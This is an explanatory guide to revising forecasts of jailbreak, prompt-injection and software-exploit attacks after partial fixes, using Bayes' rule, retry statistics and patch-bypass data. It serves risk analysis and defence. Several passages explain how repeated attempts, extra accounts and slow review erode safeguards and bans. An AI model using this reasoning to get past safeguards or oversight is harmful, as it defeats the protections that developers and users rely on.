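# How to revise the probability of an attack after a partial fix to a jailbreak or software exploit

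## What the forecast is about and what a partial fix can change

A partial fix is a change to an AI model or computer program that makes an attack succeed less often or stops only some forms of it. AI developers issue partial fixes for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Software makers issue them for exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw in a program to make it do what its owner forbids. Anyone who estimated the probability of an attack before the fix now needs to revise that estimate, and the right revision depends first on which event they are forecasting.

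Suppose a developer publishes this notice (invented for this example): "Our update now blocks the reported technique in 95% of cases." A reader might want to know any of four things.

1. Does this technique still work?
2. Does any variant of it work?
3. Will a successful attack, by any route, occur before a given date?
4. Will serious harm follow?

The notice is direct evidence on only the first question, and it is incomplete because "cases" might mean single prompts, whole conversations or kinds of harmful request. If they are prompts, the technique still works about once in every 20 tries. The answers to the other questions can differ from the first in either direction. The original technique may no longer work while a close variant does, or a variant may work but never lead to an attack because nobody uses it.

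### Jailbreaks, exploits and routes

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as a category of harm, such as violent crime, and an attack as the mechanism that draws the harmful answer out of the model. Risk combines the likelihood of a bad outcome with its severity. One attack can work for every hazard, and many attacks can lead to the same hazard, so fixing one attack can still leave a hazard reachable by others. The paper sorts single-prompt jailbreaks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. Its benchmark samples each of the eight categories but does not try to cover every variant.

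Their results also show why "route" has to be a wider word than "jailbreak". Across eight models with openly available weights, 18.65% of the answers to jailbreak prompts broke the benchmark's safety standard. So did 11.08% of the answers to the same harmful requests with no jailbreak at all. On these models a perfect defence against every jailbreak in the test would have left the plain request as a route. (The percentages do not describe ordinary traffic: the benchmark's makers kept only requests that had already drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of twelve models, and their automated judge tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.)

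The software vocabulary is older. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Maddie Stone of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, defines a complete patch as one that is both correct and comprehensive. A correct patch ends all exploitation of the flaw, and a comprehensive patch reaches every place where the flaw's variants occur. Her main example is a type of flaw in Internet Explorer's old script engine that a single attacker exploited four times in about two years. Microsoft's first patch for the case that came to light in September 2019 did not stop even the reported exploit. A second patch in November stopped that exploit and fixed one variant, but by January 2020 the attacker was using another variant.

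| Term | Meaning | AI example | Software example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack class | The set of attacks that rest on the same underlying weakness | Role-play jailbreaks, part of one category in the MLCommons scheme | Attacks on the recurring script-engine flaw |
| Variant | A different attack in the same class, which may survive a fix aimed at the first | A second role-play jailbreak | The exploit of January 2020 |
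| Route | Any way of reaching the attacker's goal, inside the class or outside it | A plain request that the model answers | A stolen password |
| Partial fix | A mitigation that lowers the success rate or blocks some variants while others still work | A filter that stops the reported jailbreak and misses the second one | The patch of November 2019 |

A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain without being redesigned for each one. Universal jailbreaks matter more than their share of all jailbreaks would suggest, because of how an attempt leads to actual harm.

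### From attempt to harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write that path as a product:

expected harm per year = *a* × *p* × *D*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year, *p* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *D* the expected damage per success. An attempt in their sense is a project, not a prompt: a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. In the full version *p* is an average over attackers with different amounts of patience,

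*p* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t* and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to give. Safeguards enter through the clock. An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests to a model that answers everything. If getting past the safeguards for those requests costs a further *E*(*r*) days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, and by then some attackers have given up.

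In an invented example, ten attempts occur each year, anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success, and each success causes $20 million of damage. The work takes 20 days with a freely available jailbreak, 50 days after a fix that makes evasion slow, and 100 days without an AI model.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers willing to give them | Success per attempt | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year |
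|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak works freely | 20 | 60% | 6% | 0.6 | $12 million |
| After the fix | 50 | 15% | 1.5% | 0.15 | $3 million |
| No AI model | 100 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05 | $1 million |

The fix cuts expected successes by 75%. No fix to the model, however good, can take them below 0.05, because that much comes from people who do not need the model. Clymer and colleagues therefore count as the model's own contribution, its "uplift", only the excess over the last row. The uplift falls by 82%, from 0.55 to 0.10. Neither percentage need resemble the share of prompts that the developer reports as blocked. (Expected successes are a rate, and turning a rate into a probability takes one more step.)

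In this model, the fix changes only *p*. Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts constant and assume that the AI model affects risk only through time. They grant that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose the inputs to err on the side of caution. Outside the model, a fix may also discourage attackers or send them to another route. *D* usually depends on measures unrelated to the jailbreak, such as hardening critical infrastructure, which can reduce the damage from a successful attack. A forecaster answering the fourth question has to consider all three factors, while the third question doesn't involve *D*.

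The chain also explains why universal jailbreaks get attention. Severe harm "requires a chain of successful steps", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models. For cyberattacks, OpenAI expects an attacker to need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It worries less about jailbreaks that work for a single task because, by its account, the effort required grows exponentially for an attacker who needs a new jailbreak at every turn.

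That is right if one refusal sends the attacker back to the start or gets the account banned. If the attacker can try again from the same point, the number of prompts needed grows much less. For example, if an attack takes 40 turns and each prompt has a 5% chance of success (invented figures), the attacker needs about 800 prompts instead of 40, which is tedious but no great obstacle for a person with a script. Whether a 95% block stops a campaign therefore depends heavily on what happens after a refusal.

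### Bayes' rule in odds form

Revising a probability in the light of evidence has a standard rule. The probability before the evidence is the prior and the probability after it the posterior. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false: a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Then

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

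The Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as how much better the hypothesis predicts the data than its negation does.

The MIT course notes *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) give the example of a disease that 0.5% of people have and a test that is positive for 99% of the sick and 2% of the healthy. A positive result multiplies the odds of having the disease by about 50, from about 1:200 to about 1:4, so the person is still probably healthy.

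The same arithmetic applies to a flaw report. Suppose the prior probability that a system is weak, meaning that it has several working routes of the kind an attacker wants, is 20%. An outside researcher then reports a jailbreak. If such a report had a 60% chance of appearing for a weak system and a 15% chance for a sound one, the Bayes factor is 4, so the odds that the system is weak rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and the posterior probability is 50%. The inputs are invented.

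Orloff and Bloom say that a second piece of evidence can be multiplied in only if it is independent of the first, given whether the hypothesis is true. Two newspaper stories about the same jailbreak are not independent in this sense. The second story adds almost nothing, so a forecaster who multiplies by 4 again has counted one discovery twice.

### Evidence about a system and a change to it

Bayes' rule in this form applies to learning about a system that stays the same, but a fix changes the system. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, drew this distinction for databases and other stores of belief. They call it revision when new information arrives about a static world, and update when the world itself has changed, as when an employer raises an employee's salary by 5%. They argued that the accepted rules for revision need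 drastic modification before they can describe update. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) objects that their notion of update depends on several strong assumptions. A forecaster can use the distinction without adopting their logic. Statisticians say "updating" for what Katsuno and Mendelzon call revision, so "evidence" and "change" are safer terms for the two cases.

If a technique fails on an untouched system, that is some evidence that the system is sound in general, but if it fails the week after engineers blocked it, that mostly confirms that the block works. A forecaster who treats the second failure like the first will wrongly lower the probability that the system is weak.

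From news of a fix, a forecaster usually learns both that a flaw existed and that someone has closed one route of attack. The example can be extended to account for each separately. Suppose the chance of a successful attack by the end of the year is 40% for a weak system and 5% for a sound one, and the fix lowers these to 25% and 2% (again invented).

| What the forecaster enters | Probability that the system is weak | Chance of attack if weak | Chance of attack if sound | Forecast |
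|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% |
| The flaw only | 50% | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
| The fix only | 20% | 25% | 2% | 6.6% |
| Both | 50% | 25% | 2% | 13.5% |

Each forecast is an average of the two chances of attack, weighted by the probability that the system is weak. After accounting for both the flaw and the fix, the forecast rises slightly, from 12% to 13.5%. This rise depends on the numbers chosen, and a less surprising flaw or a better fix would have put the forecast below 12%. The direction of the revision also depends on what the forecaster already knew. Someone who heard about the jailbreak a month earlier and moved to 22.5% should now come down to 13.5%, while someone who learns of the flaw and the fix from the same notice goes up to 13.5% from 12%.

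The change also may not have happened as described, as with Microsoft's first patch of 2019. If the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the fix does nothing, the revised probability is 0.9 × 13.5% + 0.1 × 22.5%, or 14.4%.

### Attacks that occur, that someone detects, and that someone reports

The third question is whether an attack will occur. Forecasting questions usually resolve on an advisory or a news report instead, because nobody can observe directly whether an attack has occurred. For an attack to count, a defender must also notice it, and someone must make it public before the deadline.

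Records can also list a flaw as exploited when it may not have been. Stone's tally for 2020 has 24 detected zero-days, flaws that attackers used before a patch existed. It includes a Firefox flaw that she doubts anyone exploited, since neither she nor Mozilla's engineers knew how to trigger it without shutting the process down. It stays on the list because the advisory marked it as exploited. Her best-known figure is that 6 of the 24, or 25%, were close relatives of flaws already public. Without the Firefox flaw, the figure is 5 of 23, or 22%. In April 2020 Microsoft labelled another Internet Explorer flaw as exploited and withdrew the label the next day. A forecasting question about whether that flaw had been exploited would have resolved "yes" under the first version of the advisory and "no" under the second.

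A fix can make an attack less likely but a public report of one more likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an attack, a 50% chance that the developer detects an attack if one occurs, a 60% chance that a detected attack becomes public in time, and a 2% chance of a mistaken report if there is no attack. The chance of a public report is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 10.4%. If a fix lowers the chance of an attack to 20% and the monitoring that comes with it raises detection to 80%, the chance of a report becomes 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 11.2%. In this example, a forecaster whose question resolves on published reports should raise the forecast by 0.8 percentage points, even though an attack has become a third less likely.

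## Turning a reduction in rate into a new probability

In the invented example above, a fix cut the expected number of successful attacks from 0.6 a year to 0.15. Forecasting whether any attack will succeed requires converting those numbers into the probability of at least one successful attack.

### From a rate to a probability

Let λ be the attack rate, the expected number of successful attacks per unit of time, and *T* the length of the period. Cut the period into *m* short slices. Each slice contains an attack with probability of about λ*T*/*m*, so the chance that every slice is empty is (1 − λ*T*/*m*)^*m*. As the slices get shorter this approaches exp(−λ*T*), and the probability of at least one attack is

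*P* = 1 − exp(−λ*T*)

An expected 0.6 attacks gives a probability of 45%, and 0.15 gives 14%. The rate fell by 75% and the probability by 69%.

The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that one attack doesn't change the probability of another. A changing rate is a minor problem, because the total expected number of attacks over the period can replace λ*T*. Clymer and colleagues simulate one such change. Their program places attackers' projects at random times in the period and releases a universal jailbreak on a chosen day. Projects already under way keep their progress and continue at a faster pace.

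Clustering matters more. A published jailbreak may bring a burst of imitators, and if attacks come in bursts of five, an expected 4.6 attacks amount to only 0.92 expected bursts. The chance of at least one attack is then 60%, rather than the 99% that the formula gives when applied to single attacks.

Now suppose a fix removes a fraction *e* of the successful attacks and attackers don't move to another route. The rate becomes (1 − *e*)λ. Since exp(−λ*T*) equals 1 − *P*, the new probability is

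*P*′ = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1 − *e*)

The forecaster needs only the old probability and the size of the cut. For a cut of 80%:

| Probability before | Expected attacks before | Expected attacks after | Probability after | The old probability cut by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.92 | 60% | 19.8% |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.46 | 37% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.14 | 13% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.021 | 2.1% | 2% |
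| 1% | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The shortcut in the last column works for rare events because the expected number of attacks almost equals the probability of at least one. If an attack comes about once in ten years, two in the same year are very unusual, so a fix that stops 80% of attacks prevents nearly 80% of the years with an attack. When the yearly probability is 99%, a typical year has four or five attacks, and the fix has to stop all of them to keep that year free of successful attacks. The shortcut underestimates the new probability by roughly *eP*/2 of its value, which is 4% when *e* is 80% and *P* is 10%.

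The formula also gives the cut in rate needed to reach a target probability. Lowering the probability from 10% to 5% requires a 51% cut, while lowering it from 99% to 5% requires a 98.9% cut.

The formula can give the wrong answer for a mid-range forecast. A probability of 50% may mean that the forecaster expects 0.69 attacks, or that they have no idea whether anyone is interested in attacking. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody will attack and a 50% chance that attackers are active, with ten successful attacks expected (invented figures). The probability before the fix is again 50%. After an 80% cut, the second case still has two expected attacks and an 86% chance of at least one, so the forecast should be 43%, far above the 13% in the table. When the rate is uncertain, the formula always overstates the fix's effect. The forecaster can avoid this by applying the cut to each case separately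 and then averaging the results, as in the earlier table for weak and sound systems.

### Repeated attempts

The same arithmetic governs a single attacker who keeps trying. Here an attempt means one try at the model, and a campaign means everything one attacker does in pursuit of a goal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the campaign succeeds with probability

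1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a fix lowers *p* from 10% to 1%.

| Attempts | Success before the fix | Success after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 99.3% |

The developer can truthfully announce a 90% reduction, since the fix raises the average number of attempts needed from 10 to 100. Someone who tries once is a tenth as likely to succeed as before. But someone who tries 100 times still has a just over 60% chance of success, down from near certainty, and someone who tries 500 times is almost as likely to succeed as before the fix.

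### Attempts that succeed or fail together

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose an attacker has 100 targets, such as harmful requests or tasks they want a model to perform, and attacks always succeed on one target but never on the other 99. Trying each target once gives a success rate of 1%, the same rate expected if every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success. But after 100 attempts at each target, the attacker has still succeeded on only one, compared with the 63 or so expected if attempts were independent.

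If attackers learn nothing from their failures, the retry formula gives an upper limit on the probability of a successful attack for a given success rate per attempt. The true probability is lower when targets differ in difficulty, because many of the successes are repeats on easy targets that the attacker has already broken. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after each failure, can exceed the limit.

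The gap can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two defences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested two defences of the same model on 100 harmful requests, with 100 attempts at each. The defence that stopped 99.8% of single attempts was breached at least once on 12 requests, while the one that stopped only 95.6% was breached on 10. If the attempts had been independent, the expected numbers would have been 18 and 99. The successful attempts against the second defence must have been concentrated on the same few requests.

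The beta-binomial model covers the ground between identical targets and all-or-nothing ones. It gives each target its own success probability θ and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average of θ is α/(α + β). If α is well below 1, most targets sit close to zero and a few fall easily. Given θ, the number of successes in *N* attempts follows the ordinary binomial distribution, and averaging over all targets gives the beta-binomial. The chance that a randomly chosen target survives all *N* attempts is the product

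β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *N* − 1)/(α + β + *N* − 1)

Each factor is the chance of surviving the next attempt after surviving all the earlier ones. The factors rise towards 1 because a target that has survived many attempts is probably hard to break. In all four rows below, the average chance that an attempt succeeds is 1%.

| How the targets differ | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
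|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Mildly (α = 1, β = 99) | 1% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
| Strongly (α = 0.1, β = 9.9) | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |
| One in 100 always falls, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

So after an announcement that a jailbreak now works in 1% of attempts, a forecaster can only put the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts somewhere between 1% and 63%.

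### Predicting many attempts from a few

A developer who wants to know the success rate at 1,000 attempts can make 1,000 attempts at every target, but that is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate it from far fewer. ("Best of *N*" means that the attacker tries *N* times and keeps any success.) They make *n* attempts at each harmful request, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. For large *N* the product above shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α), which gives the estimate

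share surviving *N* attempts = share surviving *n* attempts × (*n*/*N*)^α

If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3 (invented figures), about 20% should survive 1,000. The surviving share falls faster when α is larger. One remark in the paper reverses this, but the formula is clear.

Feng and colleagues tested the beta-binomial method on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, using three automated attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests for which an attack would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Across the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which applies the retry formula to each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points. If the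 first 100 attempts at a request all fail, the simpler method estimates a success rate of zero and predicts that no later attempt will succeed. In one combination, the true share was 75.2%, the simpler method predicted 63.4%, and the beta-binomial method predicted 74.3%. The beta-binomial method's largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the true share was 88.6%.

They also found that single-attempt results can rank attacks wrongly. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the other. A fix that stops the attack with the better single-attempt score may leave the more dangerous one in place.

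The experiment doesn't show how well the extrapolation works on a system where success stays rare, which is where a forecaster would find it most useful, because at least 72% of the requests eventually succeeded in all twelve combinations. A beta distribution also implies that every request will succeed given enough attempts. If some never do, the method will predict too many successes at very large *N*. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted α and β apply only to the set of requests and the combination of attack, model and judge they were fitted on. A fix changes the model or the system around it, so values fitted before the fix don't carry over, and someone has to make new attempts afterwards.

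More attempts also mean more mistakes by the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when another language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, independently each time, it will report 63% of unbreakable targets as broken after 100 attempts.

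### Developers' figures for prompt injection

Some of the best public data on repeated attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Opus 4.5 is now several versions old, but these three points are enough to compare the statistical models from the previous paragraphs. The beta and split rows in this table both match the measured values at one and 100 attempts, so the value at ten tests each model.

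| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | No figure |
| Independent attempts | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Beta-binomial (α = 0.37, β = 7.4) | 4.7% | 27.5% | 63% | 84% |
| Split: 63% of targets fall 7.5% of the time, the rest never | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |

Assuming independence fits the data tolerably well up to ten attempts, but badly after that. The split fits better than the beta-binomial, which suggests that these attacks could not break some targets at all. However, this is only one data point, and a plateau can also appear because a benchmark has run out of new attacks. The choice between the split and the beta-binomial matters when predicting over many more attempts, since their curves differ by 21 points at 1,000 attempts.

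This split also matters for a fix. Suppose it is correct and a fix lowers the single-attempt success rate by 80%, from 4.7% to 0.9%. If the fix cut the rate by 80% on every breakable target, an attacker with 100 attempts at each target would still succeed on 49% of targets. If it instead made four-fifths of the breakable targets unbreakable and left the rest unchanged, the attacker would succeed on 13%. The developer would report the same 80% reduction in both cases.

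Newer models do much better. In its safety report for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the success rate at 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark at 9.6% when the model reasons at length before answering, and 14.4% when it doesn't. Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models were close to the best possible score. The report for Claude Opus 5 uses a harder one with up to 15 attempts, on which, as Anthropic reports, the success rate rises from 0.2% at one attempt to 2.0% at fifteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it rises from 3.1% to 20.0%. Independent attempts would have given about 3% and 38%. Sol is therefore some 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 to a single attempt, but ten times as vulnerable to fifteen. (Anthropic ran the comparison, testing its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services.)

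The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, reports prompt-injection tests on which the model always did about as well as Opus 5 or better. The cheaper Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

The report for Opus 4.8 also gives results with and without added safeguards, the closest published data to a before-and-after test of a partial fix. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In runs labeled "Reasoning", the model reasoned at length first.

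| Model | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Reduction | Scenarios broken at least once, without → with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 45.26% → 8.70% | 81% | 40 → 40 | None |
| Opus 4.8 | 17.44% → 4.11% | 76% | 38 → 26 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8, reasoning | 7.03% → 2.09% | 70% | 23 → 15 | 35% |
| Opus 4.7, reasoning | 2.34% → 0.43% | 82% | 24 → 10 | 58% |

How well a fix protects against a persistent attacker depends on the percentage by which it lowers the success rate of single attempts, the starting rate, and how successes are spread across targets. An 81% reduction per attempt gave Sonnet 4.6 no protection against 200 attempts, while almost the same reduction for Opus 4.7 protected more than half the scenarios that would otherwise have been breached.

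A test of Opus 5 operating a computer is the most extreme example of that spread. Of 2,800 attempts, 0.54% succeeded, which is about 15, and all of them were in one of the 14 scenarios. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, nine scenarios would have been expected to break. Safeguards then lowered the rate to 0.25%, but the one weak scenario was still broken. In web browsing, by contrast, safeguards on Opus 4.8 cut successful attempts from 31.5% to 0.5%, and the share of scenarios broken within ten attempts from 62.8% to 3.9%, so the single-attempt figure only slightly overstates the effect of that fix.

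Most developers don't publish enough for this kind of check. When the technology news site VentureBeat compared four of them in June 2026, only Anthropic showed how success grew with the number of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in an average of 3.77% of attempts in OpenAI's tests, but cautions that this is not the probability of a breach in real use. With that average, an attacker who makes 100 attempts per target without learning from them could succeed against anywhere from 3.8% to 98% of targets.

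### How bans and detection limit the number of attempts

All of these tests let the attacker continue. Anthropic points out in the Opus 5 report that real attackers usually get fewer attempts, because each one adds to the chance of detection. Suppose every failed attempt carries a probability *d* that the developer notices and bans the account. The campaign then succeeds on the first attempt with probability *p*, or fails, escapes the ban with probability 1 − *d*, and starts again from the same position. Solving for the overall chance of success gives

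*S* = *p*/(*p* + *d* − *pd*)

The next table combines this with the rate formula. It uses the earlier fix, which lowered *p* from 10% to 1%, and five independent campaigns a year, each with one account. All the inputs are invented.

| Limit on attempts | Success per campaign, before → after the fix | Chance of at least one success in a year, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts, no bans | 99.997% → 63% | 99% → 96% |
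| 5% risk of a ban after each failure | 69% → 17% | 97% → 57% |
| 20% risk of a ban after each failure | 36% → 4.8% | 83% → 21% |

The fix lowers the yearly forecast by about three percentage points without bans and by about 62 with a 20% risk of a ban, so bans and the fix each make the other more effective.

An attacker can also open another account. If *p* is 1% and the risk of a ban is 20%, using ten accounts instead of one brings the chance of success per campaign back up from 4.8% to 39%. Bans therefore protect a model only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get, and they don't protect a model that people can download and run themselves.

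Detection also has to be quick. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering. On Claude Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%. Neither percentage can be used as *d*, because both measure agreement with another classifier, which also misses some cases, and because the system only marks conversations for later review.

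Automatically banning users after a single flag would be hard to justify. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful (an invented figure) and the system flags 1% of harmless ones, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. So a person or a slower system has to review each flag before a ban, and the attacker can continue until then. If review takes a day and a script makes 100 attempts in that day, the attacker has had the 63% chance of succeeding at least once before the ban.

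## How much of an attack class a fix covers

The success rates in the last section come from tests of particular attacks. A fix can bring those rates to zero and still fail against an attacker who changes one detail. Its success against untested attacks depends on its coverage, the share of the attack class that it blocks.

### Fixes for an example, a family or a class

An example-level fix blocks little beyond the reported attack. Stone describes a flaw in a Windows printing component that attackers exploited in 2019. In 2020, they exploited almost the same flaw again. The two attacks differed mainly in the type of message that triggered the faulty operation. Microsoft's patch for the second flaw was also incomplete.

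A family-level fix blocks many variants that share some feature, but variants without that feature can still exploit the weakness. A class-level fix removes the weakness, so no variant works.

| Level | Software example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A check for the reported input | A filter that recognises the reported prompt |
| Family | A check for a whole type of input | A classifier that judges the model's answer, whatever the prompt was |
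| Class | A programming language that rules out the error | A model that lacks the knowledge or tool the attacker wants |

It can be hard to tell from a patch which level it reaches. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of plexus-utils, a code library that unpacks archives for a widely used set of programming tools. A malicious archive could make the library write files outside the intended folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's destination was inside that folder. The check stopped the reported case and a large family of similar ones, but the boundary it used was slightly wrong, so a few places outside the folder still passed. The developers corrected the boundary in 2025, more than nine years later. Someone also rediscovered the gap independently, and it received its own entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of flaws.

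In 2016, the developers understood the weakness and put the check in the right place. Rerunning the reported attack, or many others like it, would have confirmed that the fix worked. Several other projects in the same study made the same mistake in their official fixes.

### Putting coverage into the forecast

Suppose a share *s* of the successful attacks that a forecaster expects would use the fixed class, and the fix covers a share *c* of those. If attackers don't change their methods, the fix cuts the attack rate by

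*e* = *s* × *c*

and the formula from the last section turns *e* into a new probability. In this invented example, the probability before the fix is 50% and 60% of the expected attacks belong to the class.

| Level of the fix | Coverage *c* | Cut in attack rate *e* | Probability after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 10% | 6% | 48% |
| Family | 70% | 42% | 33% |
| Class | 98% | 59% | 25% |

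Even perfect coverage would leave a probability of 24%, because the other 40% of attacks use different routes.

A forecaster who doesn't know the level of the fix can take a weighted average of the last column. With weights of 30%, 60% and 10%, the forecast is 37%. If the developer then publishes a root-cause analysis, and the person who reported the flaw confirms that the patch addresses it, the forecaster might change the weights to 10%, 50% and 40%, which lowers the forecast to 31%.

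The coverage in this formula has to weight each variant by how often attackers use it. A fix that blocks nine of ten known variants covers 90% of the class if attackers use all ten equally, but only 50% if half of all attacks use the one it misses. Developers rarely know how often attackers would choose each variant, and nobody has a complete list of variants.

### How many exploited flaws are variants of old ones

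The best-known figures on incomplete fixes are Project Zero's counts of zero-days that are variants of earlier flaws. For 2020, the count was 6 of 24. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 variants among the 18 zero-days detected by June 15, 2022, and Project Zero's count for the full year was 17 of 41, or 41%. If the classification stayed the same, the rest of 2022 had about 8 variants among 23 zero-days, or roughly a third, compared with at least half in the earlier period. With numbers this small, the differences between periods may be due to chance.

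The variants also have several causes. Among the nine from early 2022, Stone names two where the patch blocked the path the demonstration took but left the root cause in place. In a third, developers had limited how large a value could be but not how small. In two more, the original patch had worked, but a later change to the program undid it. For example, developers fixed a flaw in Apple's browser engine in 2013 and reintroduced it in 2016. The first three cases are evidence of poor coverage, but the two reversals call for a different adjustment to the forecast because they are evidence that good coverage can be lost.

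### The inversion error

It is tempting to conclude from these counts that attackers get around 25% to 50% of patches. This is an inversion error, because it swaps the two halves of a conditional probability. Project Zero measured the probability that a flaw is a variant, given that attackers exploited it. A forecaster with a new patch needs the probability that attackers will exploit a variant, given that a developer has issued a patch. The two are related by

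share of patches bypassed = share of zero-days that are variants × number of zero-days / number of patches

provided that each variant gets around a different patch. The following figures are invented.

| Scenario | Patches issued | Exploited variants | Other exploited zero-days | Share of zero-days that are variants | Share of patches bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2,000 | 16 | 24 | 40% | 0.8% |
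| Fewer unrelated zero-days | 2,000 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 0.8% |
| Fewer patches | 200 | 16 | 24 | 40% | 8% |

In the starting case, reading 40% as the failure rate of patches overstates that rate by a factor of 50. The second row shows that the published share can double with no change in patch quality, because attackers found fewer flaws of other kinds.

Other published shares are easy to misread in the same way. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, told Hurley (2022) that 10% to 20% of its purchases resulted from faulty or incomplete patches. That is a share of purchases, and researchers who sell flaws have good reason to examine recently patched code.

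Estimating the share of patches that attackers bypass requires a list of patches chosen before anyone knows which ones failed, with each followed for a fixed period. Stone's figures allow a rough estimate. Project Zero counted 58 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2021, and four of the zero-days from early 2022 were variants of these. So within roughly six to eighteen months, defenders had caught attackers using variants of about 7% of them. The true share is probably higher, since defenders miss some attacks. Exploited zero-days are also a better reference class for a forecaster than all patches, because attackers have already shown that they want those flaws.

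### Studies that start from patches

Several studies of open-source software start from the patches. They arrive at very different rates.

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 flaws in 682 projects and reported that 7% of security fixes did not completely remedy the flaw. Other researchers sometimes quote 12% from the same study, a figure that also counts fixes that introduce a new defect.

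*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) found 25,113 flaws in the US government's National Vulnerability Database that had a public patch for open-source code. Of these, 1,646 had more than one patch, and three researchers read all 1,646 records. In 830 of them, developers had needed separate patches for different versions or projects, which doesn't mean that any patch was faulty. The first fix was incomplete in 641, or 2.6% of all the patched flaws, and it introduced a new bug in 119. A record could be in more than one group.

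This rate is almost certainly too low. It includes only failures that someone noticed and recorded under the original flaw, but a bypass often gets its own entry, as the plexus-utils gap did. *When Patches Fail* (2025), an article by the security company Netlas, cites a study of 8,100 patches in which 84.6% of the unreliable ones had no public notice that they were incomplete.

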